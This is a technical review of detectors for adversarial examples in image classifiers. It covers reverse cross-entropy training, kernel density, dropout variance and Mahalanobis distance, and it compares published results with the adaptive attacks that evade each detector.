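1. They reverse each label. With ten classes, an ordinary label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The reversed label is 0 for the true class and 1/9 for each of the others.
2. They train the network on the reversed labels, minimising −(1/(K − 1)) Σ ln pᵢ over all classes except the true one. The network learns to give the true class the lowest probability and to treat the others alike.
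3. They negate all the logits before the softmax, so that the class with the lowest score becomes the one with the highest.

Suppose the reverse classifier gives an image a logit of −10 for the true class and 0 for each of the other nine. The probabilities are then 0.000005 for the true class and 0.111 for each of the rest. Negating the logits gives 10 for the true class and 0 for the others, so the confidence in the true class is 0.9996 and the non-maximal entropy is 2.20.

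Theorem 2 applies when each of the reverse classifier's probabilities for a training image is within α of its reversed label, where α is much smaller than 1/K. After negation, each probability is within α(K − 1)² of the ordinary label, and the probabilities of any two wrong classes differ by at most 2α²(K − 1)². With ten classes and α = 0.001, the true class has a probability of at least 0.919, and the wrong classes' probabilities differ by at most 0.00016.

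Non-maximal entropy depends on the ratios between these small probabilities, and the same assumption also limits the ratios. Each wrong class has a probability between 0.110 and 0.112 before negation, so after negation the most likely wrong class can be only about 2% more likely than the least likely one. An ordinary classifier with the same error of 0.001 might give one wrong class a probability of 0.001 and another a millionth of that.

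Label smoothing, a common training method, also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. It replaces the ordinary label with, for example, 0.9 for the true class and 0.011 for each of the other nine. A network that fits these labels perfectly is never more than 90% confident, whereas one trained with reverse cross-entropy approaches full confidence as its error shrinks. Label smoothing also evens out the wrong classes less exactly, because errors of 0.001 in either direction from 0.011 can make one wrong class 20% more likely than another.

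Reverse training barely changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 misclassified 7.02% of test images after reverse training and 7.13% after ordinary training. The deeper ResNet-56 misclassified 6.60% after reverse training and 6.49% after ordinary training.

Both datasets have only ten classes, and there are reasons to doubt that the method would work as well with many more. With 1,000 classes, the guarantee on the true class is empty unless α is below about one in a million. The training signal from the reverse loss also weakens. When a network starts out treating all classes alike, the gradient of the reverse loss with respect to the true class's logit has a size of 0.1 with ten classes and 0.001 with 1,000, compared with 0.9 and 0.999 for the ordinary loss. A conference reviewer asked Pang and colleagues for a test on ImageNet, but the published paper has none.

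### Detection when the attacker ignores the detector

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 in both ways and attacked each version without trying to evade a detector. They counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Two of the six attacks are new to this report. The least-likely-class method is a version of BIM that aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and the saliency map attack makes large changes to a few pixels. The high-confidence C&W attack uses κ = 10. In the table of AUCs, low confidence and low non-maximal entropy both count as signs of an attack.

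| Attack | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, reverse training | Non-maximal entropy, ordinary training | Non-maximal entropy, reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.715 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.914 |
| BIM | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.646 | 0.702 |
| Least-likely class | 0.164 | 0.641 | 0.371 | 0.778 |
| Saliency map | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.273 | 0.919 |
| C&W | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.502 | 0.947 |
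| C&W, high confidence | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.288 | 0.536 |

With ordinary training, non-maximal entropy is a poor detector. It does no better than guessing against C&W and worse than guessing against three other attacks. A likely reason is that many clean photographs also have a strong runner-up class, such as a photograph of a cat that looks a little like a dog. Reverse training raises the AUC against C&W from 0.50 to 0.95 with the same network design and the same score. The signal therefore comes largely from the training, and a defender can't expect to find it in a classifier that someone else trained in the usual way.

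Even with reverse training, non-maximal entropy adds less than one would expect from its AUC of 0.95. Confidence alone detects the same attack with an AUC of 0.996, as expected, because an attack with κ = 0 leaves the model undecided. Non-maximal entropy does better than confidence on only three of the six attacks, the ones that leave the model confident, and its AUC on those three never exceeds 0.78.

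The AUC of confidence as a detector drops from more than 0.99 against C&W to 0.00 against the high-confidence version, under either kind of training. Flagging high confidence instead would catch the high-confidence attacks but, like flagging low output entropy, would miss those with κ = 0. At some κ between 0 and 10, the model should be about as confident on attacked images as on clean ones. Detection would then have to rely on non-maximal entropy rather than confidence, but the experiment has no results for such values of κ.

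The results on MNIST were better. Reverse training raised the AUC of non-maximal entropy from 0.64 to 0.995 against C&W and from 0.40 to 0.93 against the high-confidence version. Pang and colleagues don't explain why the high-confidence attack defeats the score on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. They tried only one high value of κ, so a larger one might succeed on MNIST too.

The paper finally recommended combining reverse training with kernel density, a score based on representations, instead of using non-maximal entropy, and tested that combination against an adaptive attacker. One of the paper's three reviewers dismissed the tests with oblivious attackers, calling the problem of detecting attacks that don't try to evade detection "uninteresting" and already solved several times.

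### Attackers who don't stop at the boundary

Theorem 1 gives the confidence at the point where an attack crosses the boundary, but an attacker has no reason to stop there. Suppose a clean image has a logit of 10 for its true class and 0 for each of the other nine. The attacker lowers the true class's logit to 0, so that all ten classes tie at a confidence of 0.10, and then raises a wrong class's logit to 10. Non-maximal entropy stays at 2.20 throughout. The confidence returns to its original 0.9996, and the detector receives only this final image, not the uncertain one in between.

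The attacker doesn't have to keep non-maximal entropy high throughout the attack. In an earlier version of the paper, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial example needs to satisfy the detector only when the attacker submits it. The path in the first table, where non-maximal entropy dips to 0.31 and recovers, therefore works as well as one where it stays high. The low output entropies that Ma and colleagues measured also suggest that most attacks continue past the boundary anyway.

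Reverse training may even help such an attacker, because it evens out the probabilities of the unchosen classes whichever class the model predicts, including the wrong one. An image well inside the wrong class's region can then look like an ordinary member of that class, which would explain why the AUC against the high-confidence attack on CIFAR-10 was only 0.54.

The high-confidence attack needed more distortion than the low-confidence one. The same early version reports the average distortion of successful attacks as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, moving from the low-confidence to the high-confidence attack raised this distortion from 0.65 to 0.93 with ordinary training and from 0.77 to 1.81 with reverse training. Reverse training thus nearly doubled the distortion that the high-confidence attack needed, but a change of 1.81 is still far too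 small for a person to notice.

Ordinary networks can develop a similar geometry if training continues long after they fit every training image. The average representations of the classes then spread out symmetrically, a pattern called neural collapse. At the average for one class, the logits of all the other classes are equal, so non-maximal entropy is highest there. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked such networks with PGD on CIFAR-10. The attacked images "leaped" from the true class to the wrong one, meaning that their average representation pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the wrong class's clean images.

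An attacked image this close to the wrong class's average should have a high non-maximal entropy. But Su and colleagues did not measure this entropy, and the attacked images were more scattered than clean training images. They also confirmed that clean test images do not show the symmetric pattern, so a detector could not assume that new clean images would have a high score.

### Later tests of the idea

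Much of the later evidence concerns methods closely related to reverse cross-entropy. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports Pang and colleagues' results without retesting them, including the claim that reverse training makes a model more robust in general.

That claim is based on experiments with the detector switched off. Reverse-trained networks classified more adversarial images correctly under four attacks. In an early version of their paper, Pang and colleagues attribute this to less accurate gradients, which misdirect the attacks that follow them. The C&W attack, which runs for thousands of steps, still succeeded on every image. This kind of obstacle, known as gradient masking, makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them.

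Researchers have found the same weakness in label smoothing. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that smoothing defeats most gradient-based attacks only until the attacker takes larger steps, restarts the search or begins from a different point. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), heavy smoothing neither masked the gradients of adversarially trained networks nor made the networks more robust. With TRADES, one of the adversarial training methods, robustness fell slightly, from 52.8% to 51.9%. Reverse training differs from smoothing in its final step, the negation, so these results don't establish how it would fare, but they are a reason to distrust its gains against weaker attacks.

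Other work uses the same entropy as a training objective, without a detector. *Complement Objective Training* (2019) alternates between raising the probability of the true class and raising the entropy among the rest, on the theory that a network makes fewer mistakes when no wrong class has a probability close to that of the right one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy* (2019) combines the two goals in a single loss and attributes the gain in robustness to the more even probabilities of the wrong classes. Neither paper tests whether non-maximal entropy can separate adversarial images from clean ones when the attacker tries to keep it high. Such an attacker could add a loss term that penalises differences among the unchosen logits, just as the C&W attack already controls the margin of the chosen one.

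## Kernel density and dropout variance

A detector can also measure how close an image's representation, taken one layer before the logits, is to the representations of training images with the label the classifier chose. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a score, kernel density, and a second score, the variance of the output under dropout. Later papers often use the pair as a baseline. Both scores catch some attacks well and miss others, even when the attacker isn't trying to evade them, and an adaptive attacker can evade either.

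### Three places an adversarial image can lie

Feinman and colleagues assume that an adversarial change pushes an image off the data manifold. They reason that moving an image along the manifold can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, which changes its true label, while an adversarial change leaves the true label as it was. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for batches of images on the same assumption.

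An image off the manifold can lie in one of three places relative to the wrong class, meaning the class that the network now chooses:

- **Far from the wrong class's images.** The image has crossed the decision boundary into a part of the space where the wrong class has no training data. Its kernel density is low.
- **Near the wrong class's images and near the boundary.** The density may look normal, but small changes to the network move the boundary and flip the label. The dropout variance is high.
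- **Near the wrong class's images but far from the boundary.** The image sits in a hollow, or pocket, of the wrong class's region. The density may look normal and the predictions may be stable.

Density and variance therefore cover different cases, which is the reason for using both. Neither is guaranteed to catch an image in a pocket, a case that Feinman and colleagues concede is very hard to detect.

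### Kernel density

Let φ(x) be the representation of image x in the last hidden layer, t the class the network chooses, and X_t the set of training images with label t. The kernel density is

KD(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),  summed over the images xᵢ in X_t

Each training image contributes 1 if its representation matches that of x, and less the further away it is. The bandwidth σ sets how fast the contribution falls with distance. It is 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.018 at 2σ and 0.0001 at 3σ. The detector flags images with a low density. Feinman and colleagues use the last hidden layer because they expect deep layers to straighten the curved regions that the classes occupy in pixel space, which would make straight-line distances more informative there.

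Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the most distant images the highest scores. This is probably a misprint, since the detector they built from the formula worked as intended on MNIST.

Suppose the chosen class has three training images, with representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the bandwidth is 1. A new image at (0.2, 0.2) has squared distances of 0.08, 0.68 and 0.68 from them. The three contributions are 0.92, 0.51 and 0.51, which average to a density of 0.65. An image at (2, 2) has squared distances of 8, 5 and 5, contributions of 0.0003, 0.0067 and 0.0067, and a density of 0.005. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector would accept the first image and reject the second.

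The choice of bandwidth can spoil this result:

| Bandwidth σ | Density at (0.2, 0.2) | Density at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.94 |

With a bandwidth of 0.1, even an image in the middle of its class gets a density near zero, because it doesn't closely coincide with any training image. The score then depends almost entirely on the single nearest training image. With a bandwidth of 10, exp(−d²/σ²) is close to 1 − d²/σ², so the score depends on the average squared distance to the class. That average equals the squared distance to the class's mean plus a constant, so the score no longer reflects the shape of the class. If the training images formed a ring, the empty centre would get the highest density, and an image in that pocket would score as more typical of the class than the training images themselves.

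Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that maximizes the likelihood of the training data, and note that a larger training set allows a smaller bandwidth. The best value varies widely. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a comparison of eight detectors, used 1.26 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. A bandwidth chosen for one network can't be reused for another, because it depends on how large the activations are.

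Density falls as a representation moves away from the training data in any direction, including the direction that increases the classifier's confidence. The logits are a linear function of the representation, so an attack that raises a logit to several hundred must also move the representation far away, usually well past the training images of the wrong class. Density can therefore reveal such an attack even though the softmax output assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong class.

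### Dropout variance

The second score uses the same repeated passes with dropout as mutual information, but measures disagreement by the variance of the probabilities. With p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᵀ⁾ for the outputs of T passes and p̄ for their average,

U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p⁽ᵗ⁾‖² − ‖p̄‖²

Dropout variance is the variance of each class's probability across passes with dropout on, summed over the classes. Feinman and colleagues average over the classes instead, which divides every score by the number of classes and doesn't change the ranking. They used 50 passes, but Carlini and Wagner found that using more than 20 makes little difference.

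If a classifier of cats and dogs gives "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on two dropout passes over the same photograph, the variance is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.9, the variance is 0.005. If both are 0.8, the variance is 0, however unclear the photograph is. Like mutual information, the variance does not measure ambiguity on which all versions of the network agree.

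Dropout variance also fails to flag adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence in every pass. If every pass gives the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9, the variance of that probability is at most 0.0025, and the variances of all the others add up to at most 0.01, so the total is at most 0.0125. Carlini and Wagner set the threshold at 0.02 in their tests on MNIST, so an attacker who achieves 90% confidence in every pass is certain to stay below it.

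The case for the score comes from Gaussian processes, a statistical method that averages over all functions consistent with the training data and becomes less certain where data are sparse. Dropout training approximates a method of this kind, so the passes should disagree more in unfamiliar regions. Feinman and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which two test points are equally far from their nearest training points but have very different uncertainties. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) makes the same argument for adversarial images but notes that an attack that minimises the perturbation can keep the image near the manifold, where there is less reason for the uncertainty to rise.

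### Feinman and colleagues' results

Feinman and colleagues trained convolutional networks with dropout on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They made adversarial examples only from images that the network had classified correctly. They also included copies with random noise as large as the adversarial change in the clean set, because a useful detector shouldn't reject an image just for being noisy.

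They ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They also used the fast gradient sign method, the saliency map attack and the L0 version of the C&W attack, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The middle columns compare each adversarial image with its own original, and the last column gives the AUC of a logistic regression that combines the two scores.

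| Attack | Mean L2 change | Variance rose | Density fell | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 2.74 | 75% | 70% | 0.72 |
| BIM, stopping at the boundary | 0.48 | 83% | 76% | 0.81 |
| BIM, continuing | 2.14 | 4% | 99% | 0.95 |
| Saliency map | 3.45 | 94% | 92% | 0.92 |
| C&W, L0 version | 2.70 | 93% | 92% | 0.92 |

Over all attacks together, the combined AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN.

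The two BIM rows differ sharply depending on where the attack stops. Dropout variance rose in 83% of cases when BIM stopped at the boundary, but in only 4% when it continued. In the second case, predictions from the network's versions nearly always varied less on the adversarial image than on the original, so a detector that flags high variance would be more likely to flag the original. Smith and Gal's entropy results on photographs of cats and dogs show the same reversal.

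Density compensated on CIFAR-10, where it fell in 99% of cases under the longer attack, probably because the representation had moved past the wrong class's training images. On MNIST, density fell in 91% of cases, but the combined AUC was only 0.82, the lowest for any attack on that dataset. The longer attack produced higher variance than the original image in 61% of cases, but higher variance than the equally noisy copy in only 36%.

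Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through successive BIM steps. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the label changed. So an attack can move towards the wrong class's training images as it continues, and overshooting is only one possible outcome.

Only the two scores in Feinman and colleagues' method are independent of the attack, although they describe the whole method that way. They trained the regression on adversarial images made with the same attacks used in the test. The regression needs such examples to learn how to weight the scores, and it could learn to treat low variance as a sign of an attack if the adversarial examples in training tended to have low variance. They had criticised Metzen and colleagues' detector for needing adversarial examples in training.

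### Retests with more attacks

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* retested the combined detector on a wider range of attacks. The attackers did not know about the detector, and for each attack the regression trained on examples of that attack, which should favour the detector. The table gives averages over the attacks that had full access to the classifier. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

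| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46% | 4% |
| SVHN | 49% | 9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 31% | 2% |

These rates are compatible with Feinman and colleagues' AUCs, which average over all thresholds, but they better indicate what the detector would catch in use. The averages don't show the large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.6% of BIM images with a limit of 16/255, but 33% of fast gradient sign images with the same limit and 21% of images from the L∞ version of C&W. The high rate for BIM fits Feinman and colleagues' finding that density falls when the attack overshoots.

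Against several attacks on Tiny ImageNet, both the detection rate and the false positive rate were zero because the regression accepted every input. A lower threshold might still have separated some adversarial images from clean ones, so these zeros don't imply an AUC of 0.5. The comparison attributes the failure to an unsuitable bandwidth and to dropout variances that seemed lower on adversarial images than on clean ones.

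Studies have found opposite effects of PGD on uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), the attack raised one image's dropout uncertainty from 0.2 to 5.6. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), PGD made a classifier overconfident, and at a perturbation limit of 0.05 it classified every AI-generated image as natural. The paper suggests that the attack pushed the representations into the region of natural images. If so, it would also make a density score less reliable.

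### Did density rise or fall on CIFAR-10?

Carlini and Wagner first tested kernel density against their L2 attack without trying to evade the detector. It caught the attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. When they compared each CIFAR-10 image with the closest adversarial example they could find, the adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time. Feinman and colleagues, also using a C&W attack, had found that density fell in 92% of cases.

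Feinman and colleagues' L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changes few pixels but changes them a lot. Its mean L2 change on CIFAR-10 was 2.70, about 16 times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's L2 version needed on an undefended network. A larger change can move the representation farther from the training data. The BIM results are consistent with this, since density fell less often when the attack stopped early, with a mean change of 0.48, than when it continued to 2.14.

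The two studies also used different networks. Feinman and colleagues' 12-layer network classified 82.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and Carlini and Wagner's ResNet classified 91.5% correctly. Representations may be distributed differently in the two networks, so a bandwidth that works for one may fail for the other.

These differences are not the whole explanation. Pang and colleagues also ran an L2 version of the C&W attack on an ordinarily trained 32-layer ResNet, and kernel density detected it on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.95. This result is incompatible with the 80% figure. Suppose 80% of adversarial images have a higher density than their own originals. If we draw an adversarial image and an original at random from that 80%, the adversarial one has the lower density at most half the time. Such draws make up 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of all possible pairs. Even if the adversarial image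 had the lower density in all of the remaining 36%, the AUC would be only 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68.

The two groups must therefore have measured different things, despite the similar attack and network. The bandwidth may have differed. Pang and colleagues set σ² to about 3.8 for ordinary training, while Carlini and Wagner's description of the test gives no value. Differences in training or in how the attack picked the wrong class may also matter. Until someone varies these one at a time, it is safest to treat the density of low-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10 as dependent on the set-up.

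### Raising the density on purpose

On MNIST, where kernel density did catch their ordinary attack, Carlini and Wagner added a term for it to the attacker's loss:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max(−ln KD(x′) − η, 0) )

Here ℓ is the usual C&W loss, which pushes the classification towards the wrong class, and η is the median of −ln KD over the training images. The new term is zero once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. In the earlier example, the representation at (2, 2) has −ln KD = 5.4, so its penalty would be 4.4 if η were 1. The representation at (0.2, 0.2) has −ln KD = 0.44, which is below 1, so it would have no penalty.

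They ran the attack in two stages. The ordinary attack first found an adversarial image, which the detector usually caught. Gradient descent on the full loss then changed that image until its density was high enough. Separating the stages let them choose a different constant c for each. To save time, they at first computed the density from 100 random training images, fewer than 5% of the total.

The attack succeeded with a mean L2 change of 3.81, compared with 2.05 on an undefended network. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, 3.81 is about 14% of the brightness range per pixel, and Carlini and Wagner accept that people may begin to notice it. Kernel density therefore made the attack harder on MNIST, though probably by less than these numbers imply. The attack targeted the median density, but a detector with a 1% false positive rate rejects only images less dense than about 99% of clean ones,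 so a lower target would be enough to evade it and would need a smaller change.

The attacker doesn't need the defender's training images either. In one test, the defender computed densities from 95% of the training data and the attacker from the remaining 5%, and the attack still worked with the same distortion. A density estimate from a small sample is evidently close enough to the defender's to guide the attack.

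Carlini and Wagner think kernel density worked better on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's representations. Earlier work had found that similar kernel methods resist attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they saw no need for a special attack because their ordinary one already evaded detection.

### Attacking dropout variance

Dropout variance did better in the same study. On MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1%, it detected 96% of images made with the fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack. It detected 75% of C&W images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, again when the attacker did not try to evade it.

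Their first adaptive attack failed. They treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and gave it the logit

(1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

where τ is the detector's threshold. When the variance exceeds τ, this logit is the largest, so the combined classifier chooses "adversarial". They then ran the C&W attack on the combined classifier, looking for an image that it would assign to the target class instead. The detector still caught 60% of the results.

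The failure had more to do with the attack than with the detector. The variance depends on softmax probabilities, so no single constant c could balance the terms of the loss, and gradient descent seldom found a good image. Carlini and Wagner had used logits in their original attack to avoid the same balancing problem. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks.

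Carlini and Wagner then dropped the variance from the loss. They sampled several fixed dropout patterns, each of which gives a deterministic network, and summed the C&W losses of these networks. An image that all of them assign to the same wrong class will probably also be assigned to it under new patterns, which keeps the variance low. The loss uses logits, so the gradients remain useful. This version fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

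Evading detection required a larger change to the image. On MNIST, the mean L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner describe as about five times the baseline, though it is 6.5 times the 0.169 for the undefended network. They still call the CIFAR-10 change entirely imperceptible. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, an L2 change of 1.1 is about 5 steps per value on the 0–255 scale.

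They explain the extra distortion by comparing the attack to transfer between networks. The attacker can't know which units dropout will remove, so the image has to fool many slightly different networks at once, which is nearly as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial image that transfers needs about four times the distortion of one that doesn't. On MNIST, images made to defeat dropout also fooled an independently trained network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time once the distortion rose to 4.23. Hiding the network's parameters therefore adds little protection on top of dropout.

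Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors and considered dropout variance the only one not completely broken. It forces an attacker to change the image more, but on CIFAR-10 the change is still too small for a person to see. Better approximations of Bayesian uncertainty haven't solved the problem. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) used relatively unsophisticated attacks to defeat detectors based on Bayesian predictive uncertainty, including networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but samples plausible weights much more faithfully than dropout does. They also found conceptual and experimental errors behind earlier claims that Bayesian networks are inherently robust.

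### Kernel density after reverse training

Pang and colleagues tried to make kernel density harder to evade by changing the network that produces the representations. Training with their reverse cross-entropy loss evens out the probabilities of the unchosen classes and also gathers clean images near thin, low-dimensional regions of the last hidden layer. A detector can then accept a much smaller part of the space without rejecting clean images, so an attacker has to move an image's representation into a smaller region.

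The change helped against most oblivious attacks. These are the AUCs of kernel density on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Least-likely class | 0.842 | 0.939 |
| Saliency map | 0.858 | 0.954 |
| C&W | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| C&W, high confidence | 0.754 | 0.918 |

Density was a much better detector here than non-maximal entropy, especially against the high-confidence attack. It also detected BIM perfectly under either kind of training, whereas confidence failed almost completely. Reverse training also kept the densities of noisy but harmless images close to those of clean images. After ordinary training, their densities resembled those of some adversarial images, so a detector would have confused the two.

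For the adaptive test, Pang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's loss with the density term, again aiming for the median density of the training images. The table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as before, and the equivalent L2 change on the 0–1 scale for comparison with Carlini and Wagner's numbers.

| Dataset and training | Change per value, 0–255 | L2 change, 0–1 | Attacks that missed the density target |
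|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 17.12 | 1.88 | 1% |
| MNIST, reverse | 31.59 | 3.47 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.26 | 0.27 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, reverse | 3.89 | 0.85 | 12% |

Reverse training tripled the distortion on CIFAR-10, from 1.26 to 3.89, but 88% of the attacks still reached a density above the median for training images, so the detector would have accepted them at any reasonable threshold. That median was the attacker's target and is far stricter than the detector's threshold would be, so some of the 12% that missed it may have passed too. The defence looks stronger on MNIST, where 77% missed the target, though some of those may also have passed.

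Adding the density term also slowed the attack, from 45 to 55 seconds per image to about 700 against ordinarily trained networks and 1,300 against reverse-trained ones. Even the longest time, just over 20 minutes, would hardly hinder someone who needs a single adversarial example, though it would be inconvenient for a researcher who needs thousands.

These attacks stop at the decision boundary, and Pang and colleagues point out that the resulting images pass a density check but fail a confidence check. They therefore repeated the attack with κ = 5, which requires both a confident wrong answer and a high density. Every attempt failed to reach the density target, on both datasets and under both kinds of training.

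This result would strongly support using the two checks together if the attack had searched well, but there is some reason to doubt that it did. Ordinary clean images have both high confidence and high density, so representations with both properties exist. The attack also failed just as completely after ordinary training, where the density target alone had been easy to reach. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout variance shows how an unsuitable loss can make a weak detector look strong. A numerical fault could also have contributed. With the bandwidth for reverse training, σ² is about 0.38, so a training image at a squared distance above 40 contributes too little to represent in single precision. If that happens for every training image, the computed density is exactly zero and its logarithm gives the attacker no usable gradient. Pang and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

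They also tested attackers without access to the network, who made their images on a ResNet-32 and submitted them to a ResNet-56. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15% of the images fooled the ResNet-56. When both networks had reverse training, the density detector had an AUC of 0.85. But low-confidence images often transfer poorly, and these attackers made no special effort to improve transfer, whereas Carlini and Wagner had accepted more distortion to do so.

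### Whether the noise becomes visible

Pang and colleagues' strongest claim for their defence is that the images that get past it have "macroscopic noises". They argue that a person could see this noise, so the images are no longer adversarial examples in the strict sense. Their evidence is a set of example images shown next to the originals.

The measured distortion on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this well. The average change of 3.89 per value is 1.5% of the pixel range. This is below 8/255, a common limit for attacks that researchers treat as invisible, although that limit applies to the largest change, not the average. The equivalent L2 change of 0.85 is also smaller than the 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner call entirely imperceptible on the same dataset.

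An average can hide visible noise if the change is concentrated in a few pixels or if a few images are much worse than the rest. The example images may show such cases. But neither group tested whether people could pick out the altered images, so both descriptions are based on how the images looked to the researchers themselves. Visibility also matters less when nobody has the original to compare, because slight graininess in a small photograph could come from the camera or compression.

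The claim is more plausible on MNIST. The L2 change of 3.47 is close to the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice, and grey specks stand out against a plain black background. But Carlini and Wagner needed a change of 3.81 to evade kernel density on a network with ordinary training, while Pang and colleagues needed only 1.88 on their own network with ordinary training. The choice of network thus changed the required distortion by about as much as reverse training did, so only comparisons on the same network can show the effect of reverse training.

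## Distances, nearest neighbours and tests on batches

Kernel density estimation treats every direction in representation space alike, and its result depends heavily on the bandwidth. Later detectors also compare an image's representation with those of clean data, but they measure similarity differently. Attackers have evaded each of them, and most of the disagreement is about how much effort that takes.

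### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the representations of each class as a Gaussian cloud. The cloud for class c has a centre μ_c, the average of the class's training representations, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The score of an image x with representation φ(x) is

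M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Without the minus sign, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre, which measures length in units of the cloud's spread. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated entries with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Two images at an ordinary distance of 2 from the centre, one along each axis, have squared Mahalanobis distances of 1 and 16. The detector flags images with a low M.

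All classes share one covariance matrix. The practical reason, according to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), is that a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own. The representations in Lee and colleagues' network have 512 entries, and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, has 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix computed from 500 images in 512 dimensions has no inverse, and the distance formula needs one.

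Distance scores can also separate images that softmax can't. Suppose the features φ(x) of each class form a Gaussian cloud, all with the same covariance, and the classes are equally common. The log odds of class a over class b are then half the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances to the two class means, ½(d_b² − d_a²). The quadratic terms cancel, leaving a linear function of φ(x), which is the form a softmax classifier computes. An image with squared distances of 1 and 21 and another with 100 and 120 therefore both get odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Their distance scores, the negative of the smaller squared distance, are −1 and −100.

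Gaussian clouds imply a softmax classifier, but the converse doesn't hold. As evidence for the Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues reported that assigning each image to the nearest centre was about as accurate as the network's softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This supports using the model to separate classes, but is weaker evidence that it fits the sparse outer parts of the clouds, where a detector has to set its threshold.

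### How much the Mahalanobis detector learns from attacks

The full detector computes scores M_ℓ at several layers and adds them with weights α_ℓ. Including early layers helps because they often separated adversarial images from normal ones better than the last layer did, for example under DeepFool. Before scoring, the detector also shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises M, which tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs.

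A logistic regression sets the weights and must be trained on adversarial examples. Lee and colleagues trained it on 10% of the test images and their attacked versions. To see how much the choice of attack mattered, they trained it once on the attack used in the test and once on fast gradient sign examples only. The table gives AUCs for this detector and, for comparison, one that combines kernel density and confidence, both for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

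| Attack in the test | Mahalanobis, same attack in training | Mahalanobis, fast gradient sign in training | Density and confidence, same attack | Density and confidence, fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| DeepFool | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| C&W | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The Mahalanobis detector transfers well to BIM and C&W but loses much of its advantage on DeepFool. The drop for DeepFool was larger on SVHN, from 0.96 to 0.72. Regression weights learned from one attack can also make a detector worse than chance on another. The density detector's AUC of 0.16 on BIM means that it usually rated clean inputs as more likely to be adversarial than the attacked ones.

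The detector needs some adversarial examples, though not necessarily from the attack it will face. A defender could do without them by using clean data to set a threshold on a single layer's score, but would lose the gain from combining layers.

None of these attackers knew about the detector. The score is a smooth function of the image, so an adaptive attacker can add it to the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with kernel density. An image also scores well if its representation is close to any class centre, so an attack can get a good score by moving the representation far enough into the wrong class's cluster.

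### Separate and more robust covariances

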